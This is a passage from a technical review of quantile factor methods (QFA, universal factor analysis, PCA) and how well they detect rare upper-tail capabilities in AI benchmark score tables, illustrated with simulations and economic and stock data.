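α<sub>*i*</sub> *f*<sub>1*t*</sub> + η<sub>*i*</sub> *Q*<sub>ε</sub>(τ) *f*<sub>2*t*</sub>.

For example, two models with *f*<sub>1</sub> = 4 both average 40 on a task with α = η = 10. The first is steady, with *f*<sub>2</sub> = 1, and the second is erratic, with *f*<sub>2</sub> = 2. If ε is standard normal, their 0.9-quantiles are 52.8 and 65.6.

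PCA finds only *f*<sub>1</sub>, because *f*<sub>2</sub> has no effect on the mean. QFA at τ = 0.9 finds both factors, but only up to a rotation that mixes them. The analyst can separate them using the PCA estimate of *f*<sub>1</sub>. QFA at the median also misses *f*<sub>2</sub>, because *Q*<sub>ε</sub>(0.5) is zero. Park and Oh (2025) use a similar example in *A Data-Adaptive Factor Model Using Composite Quantile Approach* to warn against relying on a single badly chosen quantile level, and they pool several levels instead.

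An erratic model has more very good runs than a steady one, but also more very bad ones. An upper-tail capability need not lower any quantile, so an analyst who finds a new factor at the 0.9 quantile should also look for it at 0.1. If it appears there with loadings of the opposite sign, it probably reflects the spread of scores rather than an upper-tail capability.

### When the strongest models also have the capability

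In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, a single factor moves both the average and the spread:

*Y<sub>it</sub>* = α<sub>*i*</sub> *f*<sub>1*t*</sub> + η<sub>*i*</sub> *f*<sub>1*t*</sub> ε<sub>*it*</sub>.

The τ-quantile is now (α<sub>*i*</sub> + η<sub>*i*</sub>*Q*<sub>ε</sub>(τ)) *f*<sub>1*t*</sub>. The factor is the same at every τ, and only its loadings change. PCA already finds this factor from the means, so QFA adds no new one.

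AI models could easily follow this pattern. Suppose that *f*<sub>1</sub> is general ability and that a task has α = 10 and η = 2. The loading is 10 at the median and 14.7 at the 0.99-quantile. Two models with abilities of 2 and 6 are therefore 40 points apart at the median and 59 at the 0.99-quantile. The stronger model has a larger lead in its best runs, but the ranking is the same at both levels, so an analyst who compared only the factor values would conclude that nothing new had appeared.

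The capability may overlap only partly with general ability. If general ability is normally distributed across models and exactly the top half by ability have the capability, ability explains 64% of the variance in which models have it. The remaining 36% could still form a separate but weaker factor. A large overlap is plausible because the published benchmark studies find a strong general factor.

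When the overlap is complete, the evidence is in the loadings. One way to estimate them is to extract the general factor by PCA, then run a quantile regression of each task's scores on it at several quantiles. Loadings that rise steeply near the highest quantiles would suggest that stronger models gain more in their best runs, although a general increase in spread would also raise them. Chen and colleagues report that the standard theory for this two-step approach requires *T*<sup>5/4</sup>/*N* to approach zero, where *T* is the number of models and *N* is the number of tasks. With 100 models, *T*<sup>5/4</sup> is about 316, so there should be well over 316 tasks.

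### Results from simulations and economic data

Chen and colleagues tested QFA on simulated tables with two factors that affect the average and a third that changes only the spread. Liu repeated the experiment in 2026. Both generated 1,000 tables of each size and measured the share of variation in the true spread factor that the estimated factors explained (*R*²). The results at τ = 0.25 with independent errors were as follows.

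| Tasks and models (each) | Chen and colleagues: factors found | Chen and colleagues: *R*² | Liu: factors found | Liu: *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.21 | 0.34 | 2.01 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 2.71 | 0.69 | 2.54 | 0.47 |
| 200 | 2.99 | 0.94 | 2.96 | 0.89 |

Liu attributes his lower figures in small tables mainly to details of the algorithm. In both studies, the *R*² is low largely because the rule for counting factors often found only two. If all of Liu's tables with 100 tasks and 100 models gave either two or three factors, 54% of them gave three. An average *R*² of 0.47 would then mean about 0.88 in the tables where the rule found three factors and near zero in the rest.

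The spread factor is easier to find further from the median, where its loading is larger. At levels of 0.05 and 0.10, Liu obtained an *R*² of about 0.92 with only 100 tasks and 100 models. The design is symmetric, so the results would be the same at 0.95 and 0.90. The estimated quantiles were less accurate far from the median. With 200 tasks and 200 models, their root mean squared error was 0.48 at the 0.05 level and 0.33 at the 0.25 level.

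Recovery also depends on the shape of the errors. When Liu drew errors from a mixture of a narrow and a wide distribution, the *R*² at τ = 0.25 was only 0.60 with 200 tasks and 200 models. The mixture concentrates scores near the centre, which brings the 0.25-quantile closer to zero and shrinks the factor's loading.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues drew about 2% of the errors from a Cauchy distribution, which produces occasional enormous values. PCA became worse as the tables grew, and its *R*² for the weakest of three factors fell from 0.69 with 50 rows and columns to 0.02 with 500. The *R*² for QFA at the median stayed above 0.96 throughout. Benchmark scores usually have a fixed maximum, so they cannot contain outliers that large. The median's robustness to outliers makes it useless for finding a capability that appears in 2% of runs, because QFA at that level treats the successes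 as outliers.

The clearest sign in real data of a factor that PCA misses comes from 211 American macroeconomic series. Eight PCA factors explained 99% of the variation in the first QFA factor at the median, but only 26% in the factor at τ = 0.95. This is weak evidence by itself, because PCA factors would also explain little of a poorly estimated factor. In a separate check, Chen and colleagues added the QFA factors from τ = 0.9 to a forecast of economic growth that already used PCA factors, and the mean squared error fell by about 2%.

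### Two alternatives that start by removing the averages

A simpler way to look for differences in spread is to run PCA twice. The analyst subtracts the first PCA's predictions from the scores, squares the residuals, and runs PCA on the squares. If one model's scores vary more than another's on many tasks, its squared residuals are larger on those tasks, and the second PCA can detect the pattern.

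In the running example, the average squared residual is about 100 for an ordinary model and 149 for a capable one. Under the threshold formula from the previous section, PCA on the squared residuals would start to work at about 150 tasks and 150 models, compared with 500 of each for PCA on the scores. That formula assumes equal noise in every column, but the squared residuals are much noisier for capable models. Allowing for this raises the requirement to about 260 of each, still roughly half the number for PCA on the scores.

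But squaring removes the sign, so a model that scores 50 points too low in 2% of its runs looks the same as one that scores 50 points too high. Squaring also combines different kinds of spread into one number. Chen and colleagues consider errors of the form *f*<sub>2</sub>ε + *f*<sub>3</sub>ε³, where ε is standard normal and the cubed term matters mostly in the tails. A model with *f*<sub>2</sub> = 4.69 and *f*<sub>3</sub> = 0 and a model with *f*<sub>2</sub> = *f*<sub>3</sub> = 1 both have an average squared error of 22. The first has the higher 0.9-quantile (6.0 versus 3.4), but the second has the higher 0.99-quantile (14.9 versus 10.9). QFA at these two levels would distinguish the models, while PCA on the squares would not.

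Another approach removes the averages and then applies QFA to the residuals. *Common Idiosyncratic Quantile Factors and Asset Prices* (Baruník and Nevrla, 2026) does this with monthly American stock returns. It removes the effects of three standard factors, including the return on the whole market, and then estimates one QFA factor at each of the quantile levels 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

Changes in the upper and lower factors had a correlation of 0.13. If the residuals differed only in volatility, the lower quantile would fall whenever the upper one rose, and the correlation would be strongly negative. Changes in a volatility factor from squared residuals had a correlation of −0.42 with changes in the lower factor and 0.50 with changes in the upper one. Volatility therefore accounts for part of the movement in each tail, but the two tails also move separately. In Chen and colleagues' stock data,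 by contrast, the distance between the 0.01 and 0.99 factors had a correlation of 0.87 with a volatility factor, so squared residuals can sometimes capture most of what QFA finds.

Removing the averages first would also help with AI models whose rare successes depend on general ability. In the single-factor example, subtracting α<sub>*i*</sub>*f*<sub>1*t*</sub> leaves η<sub>*i*</sub>*f*<sub>1*t*</sub>ε<sub>*it*</sub>, and the 0.99-quantile of these residuals is still proportional to *f*<sub>1*t*</sub>. The analyst would find general ability again, as a factor in the best runs. If ability affected only the average, the residual quantiles would be the same for strong and weak models.

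Baruník and Nevrla chose 0.2 for the lower tail partly because more extreme levels leave fewer observations to work with. The corresponding upper level, 0.8, would be of little use in the running example because the capability raises the 0.8-quantile by only 0.6 points.

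## Can a factor be found without knowing which quantile level it moves?

QFA requires the analyst to choose a quantile level, and a poor choice can make the analyst miss the factor. The analyst could try many levels, but each one produces its own set of factors, and it may be unclear which factors from different levels describe the same trait.

Chen and Feng designed the universal factor model, which they revised in February 2026, to remove the need to choose a quantile level. It has a single set of factors for all quantile levels, and each factor needs to be strong at only some of them.

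### One set of factors for every level

With two factors, the model is

*Y<sub>it</sub>* = λ<sub>1*i*</sub>(*U<sub>it</sub>*) *f*<sub>1*t*</sub> + λ<sub>2*i*</sub>(*U<sub>it</sub>*) *f*<sub>2*t*</sub>.

As before, *U<sub>it</sub>* is the luck of the run, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If the score always rises with luck, setting *U<sub>it</sub>* to τ gives the τ-quantile of the cell. The loadings change with τ but the factor values do not, whereas in QFA both can change.

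In the running example, the two factors are the baseline, which is the same for every model, and the capability, which only some models have.

QFA combines the baseline and the capability into one number at each quantile level, so its factor value for the same capable models was 1.01 at the median and 1.5 at the 0.99 level.

Chen and Feng regard this as an artefact of QFA. They illustrate it with errors of the form *f*<sub>2</sub>ε + *f*<sub>3</sub>ε³, an earlier example from Chen and colleagues. If all tasks respond equally, QFA at level τ can find only the sum *f*<sub>2</sub> + *f*<sub>3</sub>*z*², where *z* is the τ-quantile of the standard normal distribution. Many pairs of *f*<sub>2</sub> and *f*<sub>3</sub> give the same sum, so QFA cannot separate them using a single level.

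The sums at two quantile levels are enough to determine both *f*<sub>2</sub> and *f*<sub>3</sub>. For a model with *f*<sub>2</sub> = *f*<sub>3</sub> = 1, the sum *f*<sub>2</sub> + *f*<sub>3</sub>*z*² is 2.64 at the 0.9 level and 6.41 at the 0.99 level. The sum and *z*² both rise by 3.77 between these levels, so *f*<sub>3</sub> must be 1. Subtracting *z*² from the sum at either level then gives *f*<sub>2</sub> = 1.

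### How strong a factor has to be

For one factor, Chen and Feng's strength condition is that

(1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> ∫<sub>𝒰</sub> λ<sub>*i*</sub>(τ)² dτ

stays above some positive number as the table grows. Here 𝒰 is a range of quantile levels that stops short of 0 and 1, such as 0.01 to 0.995. In words, the analyst squares each task's loading at every level in the range, adds up the squares over the levels, and averages over the tasks.

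With several factors, the condition applies to the smallest eigenvalue of the corresponding matrix. This also rules out two factors whose loadings have the same ratio on every task and at every level, which no method could tell apart.

PCA depends on the square of the average loading, (∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> λ<sub>*i*</sub>(τ) dτ)², rather than the average of the squares. QFA depends on λ<sub>*i*</sub>(τ)² at the chosen level, where each factor must be either strong or absent. In *Robust Quantile Factor Analysis*, an earlier version of the same work, Chen and Feng describe the new requirement more simply: each factor has to be strong only near one quantile level, and the analyst doesn't need to know which one.

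The order of squaring and averaging matters a great deal for an upper-tail capability. Suppose that a factor has a loading of δ on the top share *p* of the quantile levels and zero elsewhere, on every task. Then

∫ λ(τ)² dτ = *p*δ², but (∫ λ(τ) dτ)² = (*p*δ)² = *p*²δ².

The integrated square is larger by a factor of 1/*p*. The table compares four factors that all raise the mean by one point.

| Share of levels *p* | Gain δ | Squared mean effect *p*²δ² | Integrated square *p*δ² |
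|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 1 | 50 |

These four factors are equally strong under PCA, but under Chen and Feng's measure, the rarest is 50 times as strong as the one that adds a point to every run.

The two measures differ by the variance of the loading across quantile levels, which cannot be negative. A factor strong enough for PCA is therefore also strong in the universal model, as long as 𝒰 covers enough of the distribution.

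In the running example, the top quantiles actually rise by 27 to 40 points rather than the 50 in the table, because the capability boosts random runs and not the best ones. The integrated square is then about 15, which is still 15 times the squared mean effect.

The factor values also have to vary enough across AI models. If the factor is 1 for models with the capability and 0 for the others, the relevant average is the share of models that have the capability. That share is 0.5 in the running example but would be 0.01 if only one model in 100 had the capability, however strong the loadings were.

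Chen and Feng also construct a factor that PCA can never recover. The score is *f<sub>t</sub>*(1/√*N* + ε<sub>*it*</sub>), where ε<sub>*it*</sub> is standard normal. The loading on the mean is 0.1 with 100 tasks and 0.01 with 10,000, so the squared mean loadings always sum to 1, and PCA is inconsistent at this strength. *When can weak latent factors be statistically inferred?* (2024) comes close to the minimum strength at which PCA can work, but even its theory requires the signal to keep growing relative to the noise. However, *f<sub>t</sub>* also multiplies ε<sub>*it*</sub>, so it controls the spread of the scores. The integrated square of the loading therefore stays close to 1 however many tasks there are, and the universal model can recover the factor.

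### Noise in the upper tail

A large effect at the top of the distribution is harder to measure than the same effect in the middle, because fewer scores fall there. In Chen and Feng's variance formula for the estimated factor values, each pair of levels τ and τ′ contributes a term proportional to

(min(τ, τ′) − ττ′) / (*g*(τ) *g*(τ′)),

where *g*(τ) is the density of the scores at the τ-quantile. When the two levels are the same, this becomes τ(1 − τ)/*g*(τ)², as in QFA.

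This noise offsets much of the gain in the running example. Suppose an analyst compares one ordinary and one capable model on 1,000 tasks, running each model once per task. Their means differ by 1 point, or about 2.0 standard errors, and their 0.99-quantiles differ by 27 points, or about 6.5 standard errors. The difference at the 0.99-quantile is 27 times as large as the difference in means, but only about three times as large relative to its standard error.

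At the 0.98-quantile, the 11-point difference is only about one standard error. A capable model's 0.98-quantile falls in the gap between its ordinary and boosted scores, where scores are so sparse that the estimate is very imprecise.

Adding a quantile level near one already in use provides less new information than adding a distant one, because neighbouring levels share most of their noise. The indicators that a score falls below its 0.8-quantile and below its 0.9-quantile have a correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.11 for the 0.1 and 0.9 levels.

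Park and Oh, whose pooled method also estimates one set of factors, use a simulation to show how harmful this noise can be. They generated tables with 50 rows and 50 columns, three factors that shift every quantile equally, and errors with a long right tail.

| Method | *R*², factor 1 | *R*², factor 2 | *R*², factor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QFA at the 0.1 level | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| QFA at the 0.9 level | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
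| Pooled over five levels | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

QFA did badly at the 0.9 level because the errors there were large. Pooling worked because the factors also moved the lower quantiles, where there was less noise. If a capability moves only the highest quantiles, pooling can't use less noisy levels to recover it.

### Universal factor analysis step by step

Chen and Feng's estimator, universal factor analysis (UFA), finds the factor values and loadings that minimise the check loss averaged over tasks, models and quantile levels. Like QFA, it alternates between the two:

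1. Choose an equally spaced grid of quantile levels and the number of factors *r*.
2. Calculate starting values for the loadings at each level and for the factors.
3. For each model, treat the loadings as known and find the factor values that minimise the loss over all tasks and all levels together.
4. For each task and each level, treat the factor values as known and find the loadings by quantile regression.
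5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the results hardly change.
6. Multiply the loadings by the factor values to get a table of estimated quantiles at each level, and use these tables to put the factors into a standard form.

Step 3 is the main difference from QFA. Every level in the grid contributes to the same factor values, so a factor that can't be detected at one level can still be estimated from the others.

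In step 6, the analyst averages *L*(τ)′*L*(τ)/(*NT*) over the grid, where *L*(τ) is the table of estimated quantiles at level τ. The final factor values are the *r* leading eigenvectors of this average, multiplied by √*T*. This step changes how the factors are expressed but not the estimated quantiles.

A small case with one ordinary and one capable model from the running example shows how the levels combine. The grid contains the 0.5 and 0.99 levels. Either level alone gives only one nonzero eigenvalue, because every task has the same pair of quantiles. Averaging over the two levels gives eigenvalues of 2,751 and 14, so there are two factors.

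One of these factors has values of 0.82 for the ordinary model and 1.15 for the capable model, and the other has values of 1.15 and −0.82. Neither factor directly matches the baseline or the capability. UFA recovers the space that the factors span, and the analyst has to recombine them to get a constant baseline and a difference between the models.

Chen and Feng also smooth the check loss. *Smoothed Quantile Regression with Large-Scale Inference* (2020) shows that a suitable smoothing makes the loss twice differentiable and keeps it convex, so fast gradient methods can minimise it. Smoothing in effect replaces each score with a narrow spread of values around it and averages the loss over that spread. It mainly helps with computation and confidence intervals, and UFA converges at the same average rate without it.

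The starting values in step 2 matter because, as in QFA, the whole problem is not convex. Feng (2019), in *Regularized Quantile Regression with Interactive Fixed Effects*, warns that an iterative method may stop at a solution arbitrarily far from the best one. His alternative resembles the convex method of Belloni and colleagues, but with a penalty in place of their fixed limit. It estimates the table of quantiles *L* directly by minimising

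average check loss + penalty × ‖*L*‖<sub>*</sub>,

where ‖*L*‖<sub>*</sub> is the nuclear norm, the sum of the table's singular values. The analyst doesn't need to know the number of factors in advance.

The penalty also shrinks the estimates, so Chen and Feng use them only to set initial values for the factors. They solve the penalised problem at every level in the grid, average *L*(τ)′*L*(τ) as in step 6, and take the leading eigenvectors as the initial values.

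When the numbers of tasks and models grow together, the typical error in UFA's factor values shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, as it does for PCA and QFA when their factors are strong. The proof for UFA, like the one for QFA, assumes independent errors. Liu has since relaxed that assumption for QFA, but his results do not cover UFA.

### Confidence intervals

Chen and Feng could not show that UFA's estimates follow a normal distribution in general, which an analyst would need for the usual confidence intervals. The difficulty is that the density of the scores differs from cell to cell. Near its minimum, the expected check loss for a cell is approximately

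½ *g* × (error in the estimated quantile)²,

where *g* is the density at the quantile. Cells with densely packed scores therefore count more than others.

The weighted version of UFA divides each cell's loss by its estimated density, so that every cell counts equally, as in PCA. The estimates then follow a normal distribution in large tables. For an ordinary model in the running example, the weight is 25 at the median and 375 at the 0.99-quantile. The weighting therefore gives more influence to the levels where an upper-tail capability appears, and also to the noise at those levels.

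In one experiment, Park and Oh weighted each quantile level by its density, which worked well for factors that shift every quantile. For a factor that changes the spread, they found that this gave the median too much weight, so they used equal weights instead.

The inverse density 1/*g*(τ) is the slope of the quantile function, so an analyst can estimate it from quantiles at nearby levels. For example, an ordinary model's quantile rises by 0.5 points between the 0.49 and 0.51 levels, which gives a slope of 25. Chen and Feng use a more accurate formula with four nearby levels, up to 0.08 away in their simulations. At 0.99, this formula would need the quantile at level 1.07, but levels cannot exceed 1, so they suggest a one-sided formula near the ends. With the same spacing, the one-sided formula would use levels down to 0.83, and the slope in the running example changes greatly over that range.

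Using the same scores to estimate the weights and the factors could create a bias, because an unusually high score would affect both. Chen and Feng avoid this by splitting the table into four quarters. To estimate the densities in the bottom right quarter, which holds the second half of the tasks and the second half of the models, they proceed as follows:

1. Estimate factor values for all the models from the first half of the tasks.
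2. Estimate loadings for the second half of the tasks from their scores on the first half of the models, using the factor values from step 1.
3. Combine these loadings with the factor values of the second half of the models.

None of these steps uses a score from the bottom right quarter. After repeating the steps for the other quarters, Chen and Feng refit the factors on the whole table, so they do not lose data.

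In their simulations, the resulting confidence intervals are too narrow in small tables. With 50 tasks and 50 models, the errors in one model's factor value, divided by the estimated standard error, had a mean of −0.64 and a standard deviation of 1.42. If those errors are roughly normal, a nominal 95% interval would contain the true value only about 79% of the time. With 150 tasks and 150 models, the mean was −0.08 and the standard deviation was 1.07, which implies coverage of about 93%.

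### Counting the factors and measuring their strength

To choose the number of factors, Chen and Feng use the penalised estimates that provide the starting values. They average *L*(τ)′*L*(τ)/(*NT*) over the grid and count how many eigenvalues of the average exceed a threshold. The threshold must shrink towards zero as the table grows, but more slowly than √(log(*NT*)/min(*N*, *T*)). The probability that the count is correct then approaches 1, even if some factors are weak at most levels.

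In the simulations, the threshold was 1/(12 min(*N*, *T*)<sup>1/3</sup>), or 0.018 for 100 tasks and 100 models. The rule gave two factors instead of the true one in 16 of 1,000 tables with 50 tasks and 50 models, and gave the correct number in all the larger tables.

This threshold does not adjust to the units of the scores. In the running example, the second eigenvalue of the true quantiles is about 3 if the scores run from 0 to 100. If the same scores run from 0 to 1, it is about 0.0003, and the rule would miss the capability. The theory fixes how quickly the threshold shrinks but not its size, so an analyst would have to choose the size to suit the benchmark's scale and noise. QFA's rule avoids this problem because its threshold is relative to the strongest factor.

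Chen and Feng provide another rule for counting the factors that matter at a particular level. The analyst takes the fitted table at level τ, divides its singular values by √(*NT*), and counts those that are at least

*C* *N*<sup>(α − 1)/2</sup> / log *N*.

Here α is the factor strength the analyst requires (1 for a strong factor), and *C* is a constant the analyst chooses. With α = *C* = 1, the threshold is 0.22 for 100 tasks and 0.11 for 10,000.

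The same rule works for the mean. Regressing each task's scores on the estimated factor values gives the loadings on the mean, even if PCA could not have found the factor. If the count is higher at the 0.99 level than at the median or for the mean, an upper-tail capability is one possible explanation.

The comparison would fail in the running example because all the tasks respond equally. The fitted table at each level has only one factor, although the levels together have two, so the analyst would have to compare the number of factors at each level with the total. On real benchmarks, some tasks presumably respond to a capability more than others, so the number of factors at different levels should be more informative.

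### What the simulations show

Chen and Feng tested UFA on tables with one factor. They drew a base loading *b<sub>i</sub>* for each task and a factor value *f<sub>t</sub>* for each model at random between 0 and 2, and generated the scores as

*Y<sub>it</sub>* = (−0.99 + 2*U<sub>it</sub>*) *b<sub>i</sub>* *f<sub>t</sub>*.

The number in brackets averages 0.01 over all values of *U<sub>it</sub>*, so the factor has almost no effect on the mean. The square of that number averages 0.33, so the factor is strong in the universal model. UFA used a grid of nine quantile levels, from 0.1 to 0.9. The table gives the share of variation in the true factor that the estimates explained (adjusted *R*²), averaged over 1,000 simulated data tables of each size.

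| Method | 50 tasks and 50 models | 100 of each | 150 of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| UFA | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Weighted UFA | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| QFA at the 0.9 level | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| QFA at the 0.7 level | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| QFA at the 0.6 level | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| QFA at the 0.5 level | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| PCA | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The factor is present in the means, but the tables here are too small for PCA to find it. If we treat the noise as equal in every cell, PCA would start to work at about 3,300 tasks and 3,300 models, according to its threshold formula.

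UFA is hardly more accurate than QFA at the 0.9 level. Its advantage is that the analyst doesn't have to know that 0.9 is a good level and 0.5 a bad one. Pooling in the bad levels did almost no harm in this experiment.

For the QFA results in the table, Chen and Feng started from a penalised estimate at the same level. When they started QFA from the pooled estimate instead, the *R*² at the 0.5 level rose to 0.19, 0.29 and 0.51. Some of that improvement may come from the starting values, which were already close to the true factor.

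Park and Oh point out that these simulations have only one factor, do not vary the error distribution and include no real data. Their own experiments on pooling are broader, and include one in which two factors move the average and a third changes the spread. With normal errors and 50 rows and columns, the *R*² for the spread factor was 0.92 with pooling, 0.82 for QFA at the 0.9 level and 0.05 for a robust form of PCA. With heavy-tailed errors, it was 0.80 with pooling and 0.53 for QFA at its best level. Pooling can therefore improve accuracy as well as remove the need to choose a level, at least for a factor that affects several of the pooled levels.

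They also applied their method to 20 years of monthly returns for 233 stocks, using a grid of quantile levels that included 0.01 and 0.99. They then compared the factors with the average volatility of individual firms, calculated from daily returns. Two pooled factors explained about 75% of the variation in this volatility. QFA explained 39% at its best level, 0.01, and 11% at 0.99, while eight factors from the averages explained 8%. But the rule for counting factors kept only one QFA factor at each of those two levels, so the gap between the pooled model and QFA may partly reflect the pooled model's extra factor.

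In all of these experiments, the factors affect most of the distribution. Chen and Feng's factor has a loading proportional to −0.79 at the 0.1 level and 0.81 at the 0.9 level, so it raises the best scores and lowers the worst ones, as in an erratic model. Nearly every level in the grid helps to detect this factor. The capability in the running example has an integrated square of about 15 over the whole distribution but only 0.13 between the 0.1 and 0.9 levels, so UFA would have almost no signal to detect on Chen and Feng's grid.

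## How rare can a capability be before the methods fail?

In the running example, half of the models have the capability, which works on every task and succeeds in 2% of runs. A real capability could be much rarer in any of these respects, and each kind of rarity causes a different problem.

### Few successful runs

A capability has a larger effect on the highest quantiles than on the mean, but the highest quantiles are also harder to estimate. Chen and Feng offer a way to weigh one against the other. In a remark on their weighted estimator, they consider a single quantile level at which the factor is strong. In large tables, the estimator then behaves like PCA on an imaginary table, in which each cell holds its true τ-quantile plus noise. The noise has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of

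√(τ(1 − τ)) / *g*,

where *g* is the density of the scores at the quantile.

This lets us apply the threshold formula for PCA to quantiles as well as means. Half of the models have the capability, so each cell differs from its task's average by half the gap between models with and without it. PCA detects the pattern if this half-gap, divided by the noise, exceeds 1/(*NT*)<sup>1/4</sup>. For 100 tasks and 100 models, the ratio must exceed 0.1.

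The table gives the ratio for the running example. The noise is the square root of the variance averaged over the two kinds of model. The last column gives the smallest table that passes the threshold.

| Quantity | Gap between models | Noise per cell | Half-gap ÷ noise | Tasks and models needed (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | 11.2 | 0.045 | 500 |
| 0.50-quantile | 0.3 | 12.7 | 0.010 | 9,800 |
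| 0.90-quantile | 1.1 | 18.8 | 0.030 | 1,100 |
| 0.95-quantile | 2.3 | 27.2 | 0.042 | 570 |
| 0.98-quantile | 11.3 | 250 | 0.023 | 1,900 |
| 0.99-quantile | 26.7 | 92 | 0.145 | 47 |
| 0.995-quantile | 31.0 | 86 | 0.181 | 31 |

Every quantile up to the 0.95 level does worse than the mean. Quantiles between about 0.96 and 0.97 do very slightly better than the mean, but those near 0.98 do worse again because a capable model's scores are sparse there. A clear advantage appears only above about 0.983, because 1 − τ must be smaller than the capability's success rate for the quantile to fall among the boosted scores. An analyst who chose the 0.95 level would do slightly worse than with PCA on the scores. UFA needs grid levels above 0.98 to pick up most of this capability's effect.

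The figure of 47 tasks and 47 models is too low, partly because the noise at the 0.99 level is more than three times as large for capable models as for ordinary ones. Allowing for this raises the requirement to nearly 90 of each. More seriously, tables of this size have hardly any scores above the 0.99 quantile.

### Too few scores above the quantile

On average, one in 100 scores lies above the 0.99-quantile. With 100 tasks and 100 models, each row and column of the score matrix has about one such score, so every loading and factor value at that quantile depends on about one high score. About 37% of the models have no score above their true 0.99-quantile.

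In the imaginary table, the noise in a cell is (τ − *I*)/*g*, where *I* is 1 if the score is at or below its quantile and 0 if it is above. For a capable model at the 0.99 level, the noise is −12.5 in 99% of cells and about +1,240 in the remaining 1%. The capability's signal in a table of 100 tasks and 100 models has a size of 13.4 × 100, or about 1,340. A single score above its quantile therefore adds noise nearly as large as the capability's signal across all 10,000 cells. The threshold formula assumes that no single cell matters this much, so it is unreliable here.

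With 1,000 tasks and 1,000 models, the signal grows to about 13,400. A capable model then has about ten scores above its quantile, which together produce a disturbance of about 3,900 (1,240 × √10), and the formula becomes more believable.

The estimated quantiles are also far from normally distributed in the smaller table, so the large-sample formula's standard error of 12.5 points describes them badly. The 0.99-quantile of 100 scores can be any number between the highest score and the second highest. About 13% of capable models have no boosted score, so their estimated quantile looks like an ordinary model's. Another 27% have exactly one, so their estimate could be anywhere in a range of about 25 points. The other 60% have at least two, and their estimates fall among the boosted scores.

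The consistency proofs do not rule out such failures. Chen and colleagues, like Liu, keep τ fixed while the table grows, so the number of scores above the quantile grows without limit. Chen and Feng allow a range of quantile levels, but the range must end below 1.

All three also require the density to stay above a positive number, and the constants in their results depend on that number. In Liu's proof, a lower density makes the loss flatter around the correct answer. A capable model's density is 49 times lower at its 0.99-quantile than at its median. Misjudging the quantile by five points adds about 0.49 to a cell's expected check loss at the median, but only 0.01 at the 0.99 level.

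There is no sharp minimum for the number of scores above the quantile, but ten is reasonable, since the count would then vary by about a third from chance alone. The next table applies this rule to capabilities with different success rates *p*, each of which still adds 50 points. It uses the level τ = 1 − *p*/2, which is in the middle of the boosted scores. Each figure is both the number of tasks and the number of models.

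| Success rate | PCA on the scores | Quantile, by the threshold formula | Quantile, with ten scores above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 15 | 400 |
| 2% | 500 | 47 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 1,800 | 114 | 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 162,000 | 2,200 | 20,000 |

The required size grows roughly with 1/*p*² for PCA, because halving the success rate *p* halves the effect on the mean, and roughly with 1/*p* for the quantile method. But the threshold formula puts the quantile method's minimum at about the size where each capable model has had only one or two successes, and the formula is least reliable there.

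Under the rule of ten, the quantile method beats PCA only when the success rate is below about 1%. A less cautious rule of five would halve the last column and raise that threshold to 2%. Under either rule, the method has its clearest advantage for very rare capabilities, where it needs enormous tables. At a success rate of 0.1%, a table of 20,000 tasks and 20,000 models would take 400 million runs.

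PCA on the scores might also fail for other reasons, such as a strong general factor or a capability that lowers the ordinary scores. In those cases the quantile method could be useful at higher success rates, but the number of scores above the quantile would still limit it.

Every method is also limited by chance. A capable model run once on each of *N* tasks, with success rate *p* on each, has no successes with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. For 100 tasks, this is 13% at a success rate of 2%, 37% at 1% and 90% at 0.1%.

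### Theory for extreme quantiles

Statisticians have a separate theory for quantiles with so few observations beyond them. *Extremal Quantile Regression* (Chernozhukov, 2005) analyzes quantile levels that approach the end of the distribution as the sample grows. If the expected number of observations beyond the quantile still grows without limit, the estimates remain approximately normal but converge at a different rate. If that number settles at a constant, such as one, the estimates follow a non-normal distribution that depends on the few most extreme observations. A table with 100 tasks and τ = 0.99 is closer to the second case.

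*Inference for Extremal Conditional Quantile Models* (Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val, 2011) develops practical confidence intervals for this case. These intervals would describe the uncertainty more accurately, but they cannot make up for the missing scores.

Another approach is to estimate a moderately high quantile, where there are more data, and extrapolate from it (Wang, Li and He, 2012, *Estimation of High Conditional Quantiles for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*). This assumes that the tail continues in a regular way, but a rare capability makes it irregular. In the running example, a capable model's quantiles are 43.9 at the 0.90 level and 48.7 at the 0.95 level. A normal curve through these two points predicts a 0.99-quantile of about 58, but the true value is 80. The moderate quantiles show almost no sign of the second hump, so the analyst would be extrapolating from the ordinary runs.

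These regression methods also assume that the analyst observes the explanatory variables. In QFA, the analyst has to estimate the factor values from the same few high scores. An extreme-value theory for QFA would have to handle both the small number of high scores and the unobserved factors.

Some extreme-value methods are designed to find hidden dimensions. *Principal Component Analysis for Multivariate Extremes* (Drees and Sabourin, 2021) applies PCA to the observations that are largest overall, with a cutoff that rises as the sample grows. In a table of AI scores, each observation would be a model's whole column. The method would therefore analyze the best models, but an upper-tail capability produces isolated high scores in otherwise ordinary columns.

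### How far into the tail researchers have gone

The most extreme levels in Liu's simulations of QFA with a spread factor were equivalent to 0.90 and 0.95. Liu used one design with independent errors and another with errors correlated between nearby rows and between successive columns.

| Equivalent upper level | Tasks and models (each) | *R*², independent | *R*², correlated | Error in quantiles, independent | Error in quantiles, correlated |
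|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 0.90 | 200 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

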